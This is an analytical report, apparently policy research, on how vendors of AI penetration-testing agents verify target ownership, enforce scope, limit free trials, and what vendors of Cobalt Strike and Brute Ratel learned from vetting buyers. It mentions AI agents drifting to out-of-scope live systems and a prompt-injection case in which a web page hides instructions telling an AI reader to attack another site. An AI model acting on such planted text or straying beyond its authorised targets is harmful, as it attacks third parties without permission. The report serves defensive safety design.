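The two kinds of evidence work well together. The client could sign a form that sets out the scope and also post the vendor's token, which would show that the signature came from somebody connected to the target. This takes a few minutes. If a client will not add one DNS record for a consultant it has hired, the vendor has good reason to ask whether the client knows about the test.

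Sahib describes a method that could make this easier for repeated tests. The domain's owner adds one record that points to a domain run by an intermediary, and the intermediary posts tokens there when a service asks for them. A consultancy acting as the intermediary could renew its proof without involving the client or gaining the power to change the client's other records. The client would have to delete the pointer when the contract ended, or the consultancy could still pass the check after its permission had expired.

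### When should the proof expire?

Sahib distinguishes between one-off checks and persistent ones. After a one-off check, the customer can delete the record. In a persistent check, the record stays, and the vendor may look for it again later. Finding it again proves less than finding it the first time, because the record may still be there only through oversight, or a new owner of the domain may have put it back.

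Pensar uses one permanent token for each domain. It advises customers to leave the record containing the token in place permanently, because the token is public and gives nobody access to the customer's systems. A stranger who copies the token gains nothing, since starting a test also requires access to the customer's Pensar project. The greater risk is that the customer could keep testing the domain after its right to do so has ended.

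Suppose a company verifies a domain in January by posting the vendor's token in its DNS records, then sells the domain in June. The buyer copies the old records, including the token, to a new DNS provider to keep the email working. In July the seller's account still lists the domain as verified, so the seller can attack the buyer's site if the vendor checked only in January. Checking again for the same token doesn't help, because the buyer has copied it. The vendor can detect the change only by asking for a new token, which the seller can no longer post.

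Sahib's draft would require services that rely on persistent records to explain how often they check them and how a customer can withdraw permission. Services could also watch for changes of ownership and ask for a new token, or write an expiry date into the record. The February 2026 version was due to expire that August unless the IETF replaced or adopted it. The draft covers domain checks for all kinds of services, most of which do less damage than a hacking agent if a check is out of date.

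A vendor can require a new token for each one-off test. Pensar says a new DNS record becomes visible within five minutes at fast providers and within half an hour at most others, though it can occasionally take two days. That delay is short compared with a test that takes several days, but it would be impractical for a company that tests every software release, perhaps several times a day. Such a company could have its release software write a new token to the web server automatically, or the vendor could accept one token for a week and recheck the server's address before each test.

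### Keeping the agent inside the scope

Target verification determines which systems may go on the list of permitted targets, and scope enforcement then has to keep the agent to that list. The WorkOS breach and the AI laboratories' test accidents showed why enforcement is needed. Shah writes that agents "will drift eventually" and gives the example of an agent that is supposed to test a practice copy of a website but follows a link to the live site.

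The vendor could tell the model to stay within the scope, but models do not follow instructions perfectly. If an agent makes 100,000 requests and 99.99% of them stay within the scope, 10 still fall outside it. An agent could send that many requests in under seven minutes at 250 per second, the limit XBOW recommends for a first test. The target can also mislead the agent through prompt injection. For example, a web page may contain hidden instructions for any AI system reading it to attack another site.

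Shah therefore wants the vendor to enforce the scope on the network, outside the model's control. The agent passes each request to a separate program, which forwards it only if the destination is on the allowlist. The agent cannot edit the list, so the limit holds even if the agent misunderstands its instructions, receives bad ones or ignores them.

Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* recommends that, before a test begins, the operator verify authorisation and check that the controls stop the agent from reaching targets known to be out of scope. Such a check could have exposed the misconfiguration behind the accidents in Anthropic's tests.

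Vendors differ in how strictly they limit tests to the systems a customer lists. Escape's *AI Pentesting Scope* recommends a standard mode for most tests, in which the agent starts from the listed addresses and may add related systems, such as the servers that a web page calls for data. In strict mode, the agent tests only what the customer has listed. MindFort has customers list the domains and address ranges to include and exclude. A wider scope finds more flaws, because real attackers also follow these connections, but it lets software decide whether a newly found server belongs to the customer. A safer design would let the agent propose the new server and wait for the customer to verify it.

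An allowlist also can't prevent every attack on an outside system. The agent often has to visit an outside login page that it may not attack, so the vendor's filter has to check what each request contains as well as where it goes. Some flaws let an attacker make a web server send requests of its own, and an agent that exploits one in the target could reach an outside system that way. Only the request to the permitted server would pass through the vendor's filter.

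### What the industry standards require

Two new standards cover AI penetration testing. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that works on software security, reached version 0.1.0 in April 2026 and has 173 requirements. The project's overview, *APTS*, divides them into three tiers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements, meant to ensure that a product stays within scope, can stop at once and keeps an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85, and Tier 3 adds 16 for critical infrastructure and fully autonomous operation.

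The standard is thorough on scope enforcement. A Tier 1 product must validate the scope before it acts, make its scope limits immutable, keep a list of systems it never touches, and enforce a list of permitted actions outside the model. Tier 2 requires the vendor to treat the agent's own software as untrusted and to revalidate the scope periodically. Tier 1 has a broad requirement on redirection through DNS, and Tier 2 adds a specific one against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name starts to point to a different machine after a check.

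None of the standard's 173 requirement titles mentions proof of ownership or customer vetting, and the only title that mentions vetting concerns the vendor's own suppliers. An ownership check would most likely fall under the first requirement, which covers "Specification and Validation" of the rules of engagement, the agreed terms of a test. Part of that validation concerns file formats, but a correctly formatted file can still list a server that belongs to someone else. The requirement refers to three formats, according to a reviewer who asked for another example when the contributor Hinotoi-agent (2026) proposed a new appendix to the standard.

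The detailed text under these titles may include an ownership check, but OWASP's advice to buyers suggests that it is not a priority. For scope, OWASP's *Evidence Request Checklist* lists what buyers should request when evaluating a product: sample rules of engagement, an example of scope validation or a record of a blocked action, and the settings that protect critical systems. It doesn't suggest asking how the vendor confirms that customers own their targets, or who the customers are.

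This gap makes sense because the standard is written for buyers, who worry that the agent will damage their own systems or act outside its assigned targets and cause legal trouble. Some of the products it covers are in-house systems, where the customer owns the target. The people who most need an ownership check are outsiders whose websites a customer names as targets, and they are not choosing a product.

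OWASP has no certification body for the standard and lets vendors assess themselves. Astra, a security-testing company, sees the standard as a basis for claims that buyers can enforce by contract. That would give a buyer some recourse if a vendor's claim were false, but a third party whose site the agent attacked would not be a party to the contract.

The second standard, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), instead sets rules for judging whether a test's results are reliable, based on criteria such as what the agent covered and whether someone else can reproduce its findings. It was released on 4 November, and all four people credited on its page work for Terra Security.

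APAS defines an authorisation declaration and forbids operating a certified system as an "unauthorized" offensive capability, but certification does not cover a system's "misuse resistance". A vendor could therefore earn a certificate for excellent reports without showing that it keeps dishonest customers out. No vendor can earn one yet, because the Alliance has not published the companion documents that certification needs.

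### Is the check worth the trouble?

Target verification takes up honest customers' time. Suppose that in 1,000 honest tests, 900 customers can post a token in half an hour and 100 need a manual review that takes the vendor's staff two hours each. The customers spend 450 hours in total and the vendor spends 200, or 12 minutes per test. If staff time costs $100 an hour, that adds $20 to each test, which is 0.5% of the $4,000 that XBOW charged. But a security team in a large company may wait weeks for another department to change a DNS record, and a consultant with a slow client may lose the job.

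The check stops a real company from using the tool to spy on a competitor, because the company can't put a token on the competitor's server. A consultant who starts before the client has agreed will also fail, unless an old token is still in place. The check doesn't require a passport, company registration or professional history, so a student with a personal website can pass in minutes.

Someone who already controls the target's DNS records or web server can pass a domain ownership check, but that person can do great harm without a hacking agent. It is more worrying that a customer can verify their own domain and then point it at the victim's address, because this requires no access to the victim's systems. This is easy to do if the vendor verifies a domain once and never rechecks its address.

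The benefit of a domain check is harder to measure than its cost. The known attacks did not involve hosted hacking agents, so nobody knows how many break-ins the check would prevent, and some blocked attackers would switch to other tools. But the check costs so little that it could be justified even if abuse is rare. If a break-in costs its victim $100,000, a check that costs $20 per test pays for itself by preventing one break-in in every 5,000 tests.

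### Software that the user can change

This calculation applies only to hosted products. If the vendor of a self-hosted product keeps the source code private, it can make the software require a signed permit from its server before attacking each target, and issue the permit only after a domain check. Getting around this would require breaking the software's protection, which some customers could do but most would not.

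Users who can change a tool's source code can delete the instruction that asks for a permit. Pensar's hosted product will not test a domain without a DNS record. But for its Apex software, whose source code users can change, Pensar relies on terms that make users responsible for getting permission but cannot stop someone who ignores them.

The developer of a free tool may not learn which targets its users attack. *pentest-ai* (2026) runs on the user's own laptop and sends no reports back to the developer. It has a strict-scope setting that blocks requests outside the agreed targets, but the user has to turn it on. Turning it on by default would help honest users, such as the researcher whose ARTEX agent broke into WorkOS, but an attacker would turn it off.

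## Should free trials and free tiers be limited?

Many vendors let new users try a hacking agent for free. The offers range from one light scan a month to hundreds of hours of real attacks. Vendors often know less about these users than about paying customers.

### What vendors give away

AWS gives new customers of its agent, now part of a product called Continuum, a two-month trial with up to 400 task-hours a month. A task-hour is one hour of work on one task, and the agent runs many tasks in parallel. Each task-hour normally costs $50, so the trial is worth up to $40,000. In AWS's example, a test of an online shop takes 24 task-hours, so the trial could cover 16 such tests a month.

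FireCompass offers 4,000 credits, nominally worth $1 each, which cover up to four web application tests a year. Its *Hack Yourself Before AI Does* promises a working exploit for every finding, with "ready-to-run Python". An owner can use that code to confirm that a flaw is real, but an attacker could use it to break in again after the trial ends.

Several other vendors have offered real attacks for free. Synack's *Start Your Free Sara AI Pentest Trial*, which ended on 31 August 2026, gave each qualifying organisation one test of a small web application or up to 100 IP addresses. Horizon3.ai's agent, NodeZero, has a 30-day trial, after which the account becomes read-only. Aikido gives free credits for pilot tests. Penligent's *Plans & Pricing* lists a permanent free plan that covers a whole test, from finding systems to confirming flaws. The paid plans start at $39.92 a month and add features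 such as ways to evade a website's firewall.

XBOW seems to have added a free trial. CodeAnt AI, a competitor, wrote in July 2026 that XBOW didn't offer one, but by late November AWS's software marketplace listed a free trial alongside a $50,000 package of credits.

Some free tiers offer much less. Intruder's includes five infrastructure licences, and Beagle Security's *Choose the perfect plan for your team* lists a free tier with one "lite" test a month after a 10-day trial of the full product.

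Open-source agents have no such limits. A user can install *pentest-ai* without an account and connect it to a model on their own computer.

| Free offer | Check on the user | Check on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Synack, until August 2026 | Staff review the organisation | Staff approve the target |
| AWS | AWS account | Domain check |
| Aikido | Account | Domain check |
| FireCompass | Staff review the application and accept only verified business users | Terms require permission |
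| NodeZero | Company email address | None described in the sign-up guide |
| Penligent | None listed with the plan | None listed with the plan |
| pentest-ai | None | Terms only |

In April 2026, FireCompass' *Start Free* promised "instant activation", but staff now review each application first. The company says the review ensures safe and authorised use, but its sign-up pages describe no technical check that the user controls the target.

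### Why free access is a separate problem

A paying customer leaves a payment record that investigators can follow. Criminals can use stolen cards, but they need a working card for each account, and the bank may block it. FireCompass and Synack didn't ask for a card, so they had to identify users another way.

Free accounts are also easy to replace, because a user who has used up the credit or been banned can sign up again under another name. According to *Horizon3.ai User Documentation*, a company email address can be used for only one NodeZero trial. Anyone who owns a domain can create more addresses on it, so this limit is weak unless Horizon3.ai also counts trials by domain.

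Finally, the vendor pays for the computing, so it has a reason to limit free use even if it doesn't care about attacks on other people's websites. People who just want to avoid paying will open repeat accounts too, which adds to the vendor's bill. But a cap that protects the vendor's budget may still allow several attacks.

### What a $50 credit could buy

The Cairn campaign against online shops gives a rough idea of what free credit is worth to an attacker. NorForge estimated that attack projects cost about $5 each on average, including failures, and that about 10% succeeded, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). The campaign's estimated total cost implies slightly less, about $4 per site.

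Suppose a vendor gives each new user a $50 credit and each attempt costs $4.50. The credit pays for about 11 attempts. If one in ten succeeds, the user can expect 1.1 breaches on average and has a 69% chance (1 − 0.9¹¹) of at least one. Credits from a hundred such accounts would have paid for the whole Cairn campaign.

| Assumption | Attempts | Expected breaches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
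| Original example | 11 | 1.1 | 69% |
| Success rate is 5% instead of 10% | 11 | 0.6 | 43% |
| Attempts cost a quarter as much | 44 | 4.4 | 99% |
| Attempts cost ten times as much | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |

The example assumes that the vendor doesn't check targets, that its agent does as well as Cairn on similar sites, and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. It also assumes the credit buys $50 worth of tokens. NorForge lacks token counts for the agents, and the attackers it covers had different ideas of when a job was complete, so both the cost and the success rate are uncertain.

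The success rate can be much higher. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a separate Cairn campaign in August and September, which the security company Palo Alto Networks linked to Chinese intelligence collection. The attackers got into 10 of at least 19 target organisations. At that rate, 11 attempts would produce nearly six breaches. But some of these operations lasted more than 50 hours, and the attackers had collected passwords for at least one target in advance. A $50 credit might not cover 11 such attempts.

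Costs can also be lower when the target is known to be vulnerable. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the AI security laboratory Irregular, agents solved several challenges for less than $1 per success and others for $1 to $10. These figures exclude the cost of developing the agent. On a live website, the agent may also spend hours looking for a flaw that isn't there.

As model prices fall, a fixed credit buys attackers more attempts. According to heeki's *The token bill arrives*, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4 Pro model by 75%. A further cut of that size across the models an agent uses would raise the number of attempts the credit covers from 11 to 44.

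The choice of model can matter even more. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* reports estimates of 3 cents per benchmark test for DeepSeek V4-Flash and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5. A vendor whose agent uses an expensive model gives away fewer attempts per dollar, although a better model may succeed more often.

The dollar value of a free credit is a poor measure of how much harm a user could do with it, because vendors charge far more than the cost of tokens. At AWS's prices, $50 buys one task-hour, and the smallest test in its examples needs about three and a half task-hours. The risk from FireCompass's four tests a year is easier to estimate. If each test had a 10% chance of success, a dishonest user would have a 34% chance of at least one breach. A vendor that wants to limit harm should therefore cap the number of targets, because a cap in dollars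 allows more attacks each time prices fall.

Free credit would matter most to attackers who lack the skill to run a tool like Cairn. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) reports that in tests by Irregular and Wiz, agents completed hacking tasks for under $50 in model costs, while people would typically have charged close to $100,000 for the same work.

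### Comparing the limits

Vendors can restrict free use in at least six ways.

| Limit on free use | Effect on an attacker | Effect on a small honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Practice targets only | Cannot attack anyone with the free product | Learns how the agent works, but nothing about their own site |
| Scanning without exploitation | Has to work out which flaws are real and how to use them | Has to sort real flaws from false alarms |
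| Verified domains only | Has to control the target or trick the check | Often loses half an hour, or longer if someone else manages the domain |
| Capped credits | Has to open more accounts | Can run only a few tests |
| Findings withheld until verification | Gets no report | Has to pass the check before reading the results |
| No free access | Has to pay, steal a card or use free software | Has to pay or go without |

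Withholding findings is the worst of these for the target's owner, because the agent has already attacked the site by the time the vendor asks for proof. If the user lied, the agent has broken into a stranger's system from the vendor's servers, and withholding the report only prevents the user from exploiting the findings.

Free trials appeal to vendors because users see something useful before they have to do any work. Aikido gets much of the same benefit with less risk because its agent attacks only after a domain check. An Aikido representative said on Product Hunt's *Aikido Attack* page that this check comes at the end of set-up, so users know the details and price before they need help from their IT department.

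Banning exploitation in free trials and free tiers is less useful than it looks. Attackers can already get free scanners, so a vendor's free scan adds little. But the ban would also stop the agent from exploiting a flaw to confirm that it is real, and for honest users that is much of what makes a hacking agent better than a scanner. A small charity, for example, may have nobody who can tell which of 40 warnings matter.

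Credit caps work well against people who want free tests of their own site, but poorly against attackers who can automate sign-ups. A domain check doesn't have this weakness, because an attacker still has to pass it for each target, and opening more accounts doesn't make a stranger's website easier to verify.

The best free trial or free tier would let anyone attack a practice site and let users attack their own sites after a domain ownership check. It would also cap the number of targets to control the vendor's costs. The vendor would still need to recheck the target's address during the test.

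Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude individuals on free plans from their trusted-access programmes. This makes more sense for a general model than for a hosted hacking agent, because the general model's developer can't easily apply a domain check to a conversation about exploits. It has to rely more on knowing who the user is, and a payment record supplements the ID check.

### What happened when Rapid7 restricted its free editions

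Rapid7 sells Metasploit, a long-established toolkit for penetration testers. In 2015 it offered a paid Pro edition, a free Community edition, and the open-source Metasploit Framework. From 19 April that year, anyone outside the US and Canada who wanted the Community edition or a trial of Pro had to give Rapid7 information about themselves or their organisation and wait for approval, according to the company's *Availability of Metasploit Community & Metasploit Pro Trials Outside US & Canada* (2015).

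The reason was US export law, which restricted the products partly because they contained encryption. Rapid7 also pointed to growing regulation of intrusion software. It told users to expect to wait up to 48 hours, and said most people outside government would get a licence. Government agencies in other countries generally needed approval from the US Department of Commerce. Existing licences remained valid until they expired. Pro trials lasted 14 days, and Community edition licences lasted up to a year.

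By December, users had sent many questions, and Rapid7 (2015) published a list of common mistakes. Some applicants had left the address blank or typed strings such as "12345". Some government agencies had not said that they were government agencies. Rapid7's lawyers reviewed every application by hand, and the company acknowledged that the process "may seem cumbersome".

Honest applicants could also fail for reasons unrelated to risk. Rapid7 could not validate addresses written in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic or Cyrillic characters, and it asked people to leave out accents. It also required a street address, so applicants who gave only a city and district could not pass. A criminal could copy a real address in Latin letters from any business directory.

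Criminals could pass the check, which shows the limits of asking applicants who they are without asking what they plan to attack. This was not a failure by Rapid7, because the check was not designed to catch criminals. Anyone Rapid7 refused could also download the open-source Framework, which the company left available worldwide without review.

Rapid7's *Metasploit Pro Free Trial* still requires a review of every trial request from outside the US and Canada to determine whether the applicant is a restricted government user. Evidently, a vendor can run such a check for more than a decade and still offer free trials.

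### Do limits hurt schools, charities and volunteers?

The main argument for generous free access is that attackers also target organisations with small budgets. The targets in the campaign that Palo Alto Networks investigated included four human rights and civil-society groups. The attackers also broke into a US teachers' union, where their software logged access to more than a million member records. Zorz notes that the flaws were familiar, such as weak passwords and old, publicly known vulnerabilities. A routine test might have found some of them before the attackers did.

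Paid tests have become cheaper, but not everyone can afford them. AWS has no minimum fee, and its example test of a small application costs $173. A school might be able to pay that once, but it could not pay $1,200 a month for AWS's example of routine tests on a shopping site, or $50,000 for XBOW's package.

Free access with a domain check would help most small organisations that run their own websites. Several current offers rely on identity checks, which are harder for these organisations to pass. FireCompass accepts only verified enterprise users, and Synack limited its trial to "commercial or government organizations", which may have ruled out charities. A volunteer who uses a personal email address can't start a NodeZero trial that requires a company address, but a criminal can buy a domain and set one up in minutes.

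A domain check doesn't work for everyone, though. Many schools and clubs use a website builder or a shared platform, and they have no right to authorise an attack on it. The platform's operator can authorise a test, and a single test could protect every school on the platform. Small organisations also lose track of who manages their domain, so some would need a manual review.

Volunteer software projects, by contrast, often need to test code that other people install. A project can run a copy on its own machine and attack that, which harms nobody and needs no domain check. *pentest-ai* can do this for free and includes a deliberately vulnerable application for practice. A hosted vendor could do the same by running the project's code on a closed network where the vendor's agent can attack only that copy.

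Maintainers who don't join Anthropic's programme can still use its general models to review code and fix known flaws, but the safeguards may block them from proving that a flaw is exploitable. A free, isolated test would be most useful at that point, because it would let the project seek the proof it needs without giving the agent access to anyone else's system.

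## What happened when sellers of older hacking tools vetted buyers?

Sellers of penetration-testing software vetted their buyers long before hacking agents existed. The best-documented case is Cobalt Strike, a program from 2012 that is unrelated to the testing company Cobalt. Its owners screened buyers, but it still became one of criminals' standard tools, mostly through pirated copies.

### What Cobalt Strike does

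Cobalt Strike helps testers work inside a network once they have found a way in. The tester gets a small program called Beacon onto one machine, for example by sending an employee a link or an attachment. Beacon contacts a command-and-control server, a computer from which the tester sends it instructions. The tester can use Beacon to examine the machine, copy files and install more software. A company that buys such a test learns whether its staff would notice an intruder.

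Criminals follow the same steps and finish by stealing data or installing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A person has to choose each step, so Cobalt Strike automates less than a hacking agent. But the UK's National Crime Agency says the guides and training videos that come with legal versions let criminals use it with little skill or money.

### How its owners screened buyers

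According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), Cobalt Strike's current owner, Fortra, vets buyers and requires them to obey usage restrictions and export controls. The software also helps investigators trace misuse. According to the security company ReliaQuest, researchers can extract a licence ID from the program that Cobalt Strike plants on a victim's machine. A customer whose ID turned up in a ransomware attack would face questions, but an ID in a pirated copy doesn't identify the criminal using it.

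The ransomware gang Conti got past the vetting in 2021 through a middleman. Krebs on Security (2022) found in the gang's leaked chats that Conti spent $60,000 over several months to get a valid licence. About half appears to have paid for the licence, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for Conti. A check on the company's registration, address and owners might have found nothing wrong.

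The vetting did double the price, which might have put off a small-time criminal. But $60,000 was about 0.03% of the $180 million or more that Conti took that year.

Sales restrictions also affected some defenders. *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (Vumetric, 2024) quotes a critic who objected that a previous owner of Cobalt Strike had limited security vendors' ability to buy licences. Many vendors write software that detects intruders, so the limits may have made pirated copies harder to catch.

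### How pirated copies spread

Customers run Cobalt Strike on their own machines, so each of them has a copy that someone can steal. Criminals "crack" a stolen copy by removing the protections against unlicensed use. The National Crime Agency says criminals have downloaded pirated and unlicensed versions from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s.

Vetting can't easily prevent this, because a single leak is enough. Suppose a seller has 1,000 customers and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking a copy in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 63% in the first year (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and more than 99% over five years. Even if better vetting halved each customer's risk, the five-year chance would still be 92%.

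Microsoft linked ransomware associated with the pirated copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Attackers also used pirated copies against Costa Rica's government and Ireland's health service. Microsoft also saw hackers acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use them.

Fortra changed Cobalt Strike to block the methods criminals had used to crack older versions, and worked with websites to remove pirated copies. But neither step disabled the copies criminals already had. The *2025 Year in Review* (2026) from Recorded Future, which tracks attackers' servers, lists leaked source code among the reasons Cobalt Strike remained so common.

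Vetting may still have kept many criminals from buying Cobalt Strike directly. Their heavy use of pirated copies is consistent with that, but free copies would have attracted them anyway. It is hard to separate the two explanations without figures on how many applicants its owners refused.

### The 2023 court action and Operation Morpheus

On 31 March 2023 a US federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among healthcare organisations, to disrupt servers running pirated copies of Fortra's hacking tool. The three notified internet providers and national response teams, which helped take the servers offline. They had argued, among other things, that criminals infringed copyright by copying and altering Fortra's and Microsoft's code.

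The number of Cobalt Strike servers returned to its earlier range within a few weeks, according to Recorded Future's *2023 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2024). The order covered only named addresses and domains, so criminals could set up new servers elsewhere. Spamhaus, which tracks servers that criminals use to control hacked machines, counted 26% more Cobalt Strike servers in the last three months of 2023 than in the previous quarter (*Botnet Threat Update Q4 2023*).

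A larger police operation, Morpheus, followed in the last week of June 2024. The National Crime Agency led it after working with other police forces and private companies for more than two and a half years. The operation targeted 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) had been taken down by the end of the week.

Criminals seem to have replaced these servers too. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2025) reports 12% more Cobalt Strike servers in the second half of 2024 than in the first.

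### Did unauthorised copies really fall by 80%?

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% over two years. Fortra didn't explain how it had counted them, but ITPro reports that the figure refers to copies observed each day.

A daily count depends on how many servers criminals start and how long each one runs. Suppose criminals start 100 servers a day and each runs for 20 days before someone shuts it down. On any given day, 2,000 are running. If faster takedowns cut each server's life to 4 days, the daily count falls by 80%, to 400, even though criminals are starting as many servers as before.

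Fortra says the average time between detecting a server and taking it down fell to less than a week in the US and less than two weeks worldwide. Faster takedowns could explain part of the 80%, but Fortra hasn't published enough data to show how much.

Taking servers down sooner still helps victims, because an attacker who loses a server may lose contact with the machines controlled through it. But takedowns at this pace would come too late to stop many hacking agents, since those in the Cairn campaign typically broke in within about a day.

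Spamhaus counts the servers it identifies over each six-month period, so its figures are less sensitive to how long each server runs. They show a smaller fall at the time of Fortra's announcement. The count fell by 34% between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. It then rose by 10% in the first half of 2025, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2025). Fortra's figure covers two years from spring 2023, so the periods don't quite match.

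The large fall came later, in the first half of 2026, when the count dropped by 68% to 1,110, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026). That is 80% below the level of late 2023, but Spamhaus recorded it more than a year after Fortra announced its own figure.

Some of the latest fall may reflect a temporary spike in the previous period. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp, short-lived rise in Cobalt Strike servers in December 2025. If Spamhaus counted those servers, its figure would have fallen in the next period even if ordinary criminal use had stayed the same.

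### Did attackers move to other tools?

Sliver and Havoc are free, open-source programs that do much the same job as Cobalt Strike. The figures for the first two periods in the table come from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024), and the rest come from Spamhaus' later updates.

| Period | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Havoc | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 140 | 6,568 |
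| January to June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 163 | 4,176 |
| July to December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 192 | 4,424 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 458 | 5,742 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 515 | 5,870 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 357 | 4,475 |

From the first period to the last, Cobalt Strike lost 4,518 servers, while the free tools Sliver and Havoc together gained 2,425, equal to about half of that loss. This is a rough measure of displacement, and it is lower than the 75% assumed in the earlier worked example on vetting.

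It could be wrong in either direction. One attacker can run many servers, some may have moved to tools not in the table, and newcomers may have chosen Sliver without ever using Cobalt Strike. The timing also doesn't fit a simple switch, because Sliver fell too when Cobalt Strike fell sharply in early 2024, and both rose in early 2025. Spamhaus leaves open whether the 2026 fall came from disruption, a change in attackers' methods, or both.

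Recorded Future's figures are also hard to interpret. Cobalt Strike's share of the attack-tool servers the company detected fell from about two-thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025. But the number of Cobalt Strike detections fell only slightly, and the share fell partly because the company had started tracking more tools.

Clearer evidence of switching comes from a different kind of tool, a criminal program called QakBot. The FBI took down the network behind it in August 2023. According to Recorded Future, TA577, the main group using QakBot, soon switched to two other programs, Pikabot and DarkGate. Police had not arrested the group's members, who already knew how to attack and where to find a replacement.

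### Brute Ratel

In 2020 the security researcher Chetan Nayak released Brute Ratel, a commercial rival to Cobalt Strike. Nayak sold it only to registered companies and to individuals with an official business email address, after checking the business or the person's work history. In July 2022 Palo Alto Networks reported a malicious Brute Ratel file that none of 56 antivirus products had flagged.

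Nayak said that an unhappy employee of a customer had leaked a licence, which he then revoked. Vitali Kremez of the security company AdvIntel said that former members of Conti had set up fake US companies to get around the checks and buy licences. A check on past employment could not have stopped the leak, because the customer was genuine, but it might have exposed a fake company if Nayak had asked for references and confirmed them independently.

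Nayak could revoke a licence, but he had much less power over cracked copies, and one leaked on criminal forums later in 2022. Spamhaus says detections have risen significantly since then, and it attributes the frequent detections to one criminal group. They were still far fewer than Cobalt Strike's, with 67 servers detected in the second half of 2024 compared with 3,737 for Cobalt Strike.

### Where GitHub draws the line

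Open-source hacking agents have no seller to vet their users, but the website that hosts the code can remove it. GitHub, where Autumn-27 published ARTEX, has had a detailed policy on this since 2021.

The policy grew out of a dispute over code that a researcher known as Jang uploaded to GitHub in March 2021. The code was a working example of an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software, and hackers were already exploiting the same flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code. Defenders use such examples to check whether their systems are vulnerable. Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021) reports that researchers accused GitHub of policing legitimate research because it affected a Microsoft product.

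GitHub published a draft policy in April, invited comments for a month and issued the final version in June. SecurityWeek reported that Mike Hanley, GitHub's chief security officer, told researchers the policy distinguished "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code in support of security research". Many researchers disliked the draft. In GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), Hanley acknowledged that readers could have taken some of the wording as hostile to dual-use projects. The final version explicitly allows such projects.

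GitHub's current policy lets people publish exploits and malware for research. It forbids them to use the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", for example to deliver malware to victims or run a command-and-control server.

In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may also restrict dual-use code to disrupt an attack that uses the site to deliver it. GitHub usually requires people to log in to see the code and removes it only as a last resort. The owner can appeal.

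Under this policy, a developer can normally publish a hacking agent for authorised testing. An attacker who downloads it and runs it on a rented server commits the crime outside GitHub. GitHub would have a stronger reason to act if the attacker made hacked machines fetch malicious code from the site during an attack. Even then, an attack that only copies data may not fit the policy's list of harms, which includes "data loss" but not theft.

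By the time ARTEX's author closed it, too many copies existed for a restriction to have much effect, and under GitHub's policy, restrictions are not meant to purge every copy of a tool. A restriction in the first days, before attackers adopted the tool, might have helped. But GitHub would have had to predict the abuse, and would also have taken the tool away from honest testers.

A restriction would also have revived the 2021 argument over Microsoft's direct interest in what its subsidiary GitHub removes. Zorz reports that attackers used ARTEX to find leaked passwords and keys on GitHub, then used them to break into Microsoft's cloud customers.

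### When terms of service fail to protect a seller

A denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic until real visitors can't get through. Many websites have sold these attacks by subscription as "stress testing". Their terms of service often allowed customers to attack only systems they owned or had permission to test.

Matthew Gatrel, from Illinois, ran one of these sites, DownThem. He also ran AmpNode, which rented out servers already set up for such attacks. In September 2021 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him of three felonies: unauthorised impairment of a protected computer, conspiracy to commit that offence, and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. In June 2022 a judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

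The evidence described by the US Justice Department suggests that terms of service would have been a weak defence. DownThem's records showed more than 2,000 registered users and more than 200,000 attacks, including some on homes, schools and local government websites. Gatrel advised customers on how to knock particular kinds of systems offline and get round protective services. To win over potential customers, he sometimes attacked the target they had in mind and sent them a screenshot to prove it was offline.

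Failing to check who owns a target can count against a seller. US authorities seized dozens of stress-testing domains in December 2022. In an affidavit, an FBI agent noted that when the FBI tested the sites, none asked it to confirm that it owned the computer it was attacking. The agent argued that a legitimate service would have asked.

Vendors of hosted hacking agents are in a much better position than Gatrel if they believe their customers have permission, but their own records could show that they knew otherwise. If a vendor's support staff help a customer get past a firewall after the customer has admitted that the site belongs to a competitor, a ticked authorisation box won't help the vendor much in court. A domain check would be better evidence of good faith.

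### Copied programs and hosted agents

Many of the problems with Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel arose because customers run them on their own machines. The table compares these programs with hosted and open-source agents.

| | Licensed program | Hosted agent | Open-source agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal buys through a front company | Gets a full copy to keep | Gets an account that the vendor can close | Has no need to buy |
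| A customer leaks access | Others can crack and share the copy | Others can use one account until the vendor closes it | Has nothing to leak |
| Investigators can recognise unauthorised use | Often, because the copy is unlicensed | From the vendor's logs, if they know who owns the target | Not from the software |

Hosting could make it much harder for a gang to get a tool through a middleman, as Conti did. A legitimate company could still open an account with a hosted vendor and let a gang use it, and customer vetting would probably miss that. But the gang would then have to enter each victim's domain, and it would normally fail the domain check. Cobalt Strike's owner had no comparable chance to intervene, because customers used their own machines to choose targets.

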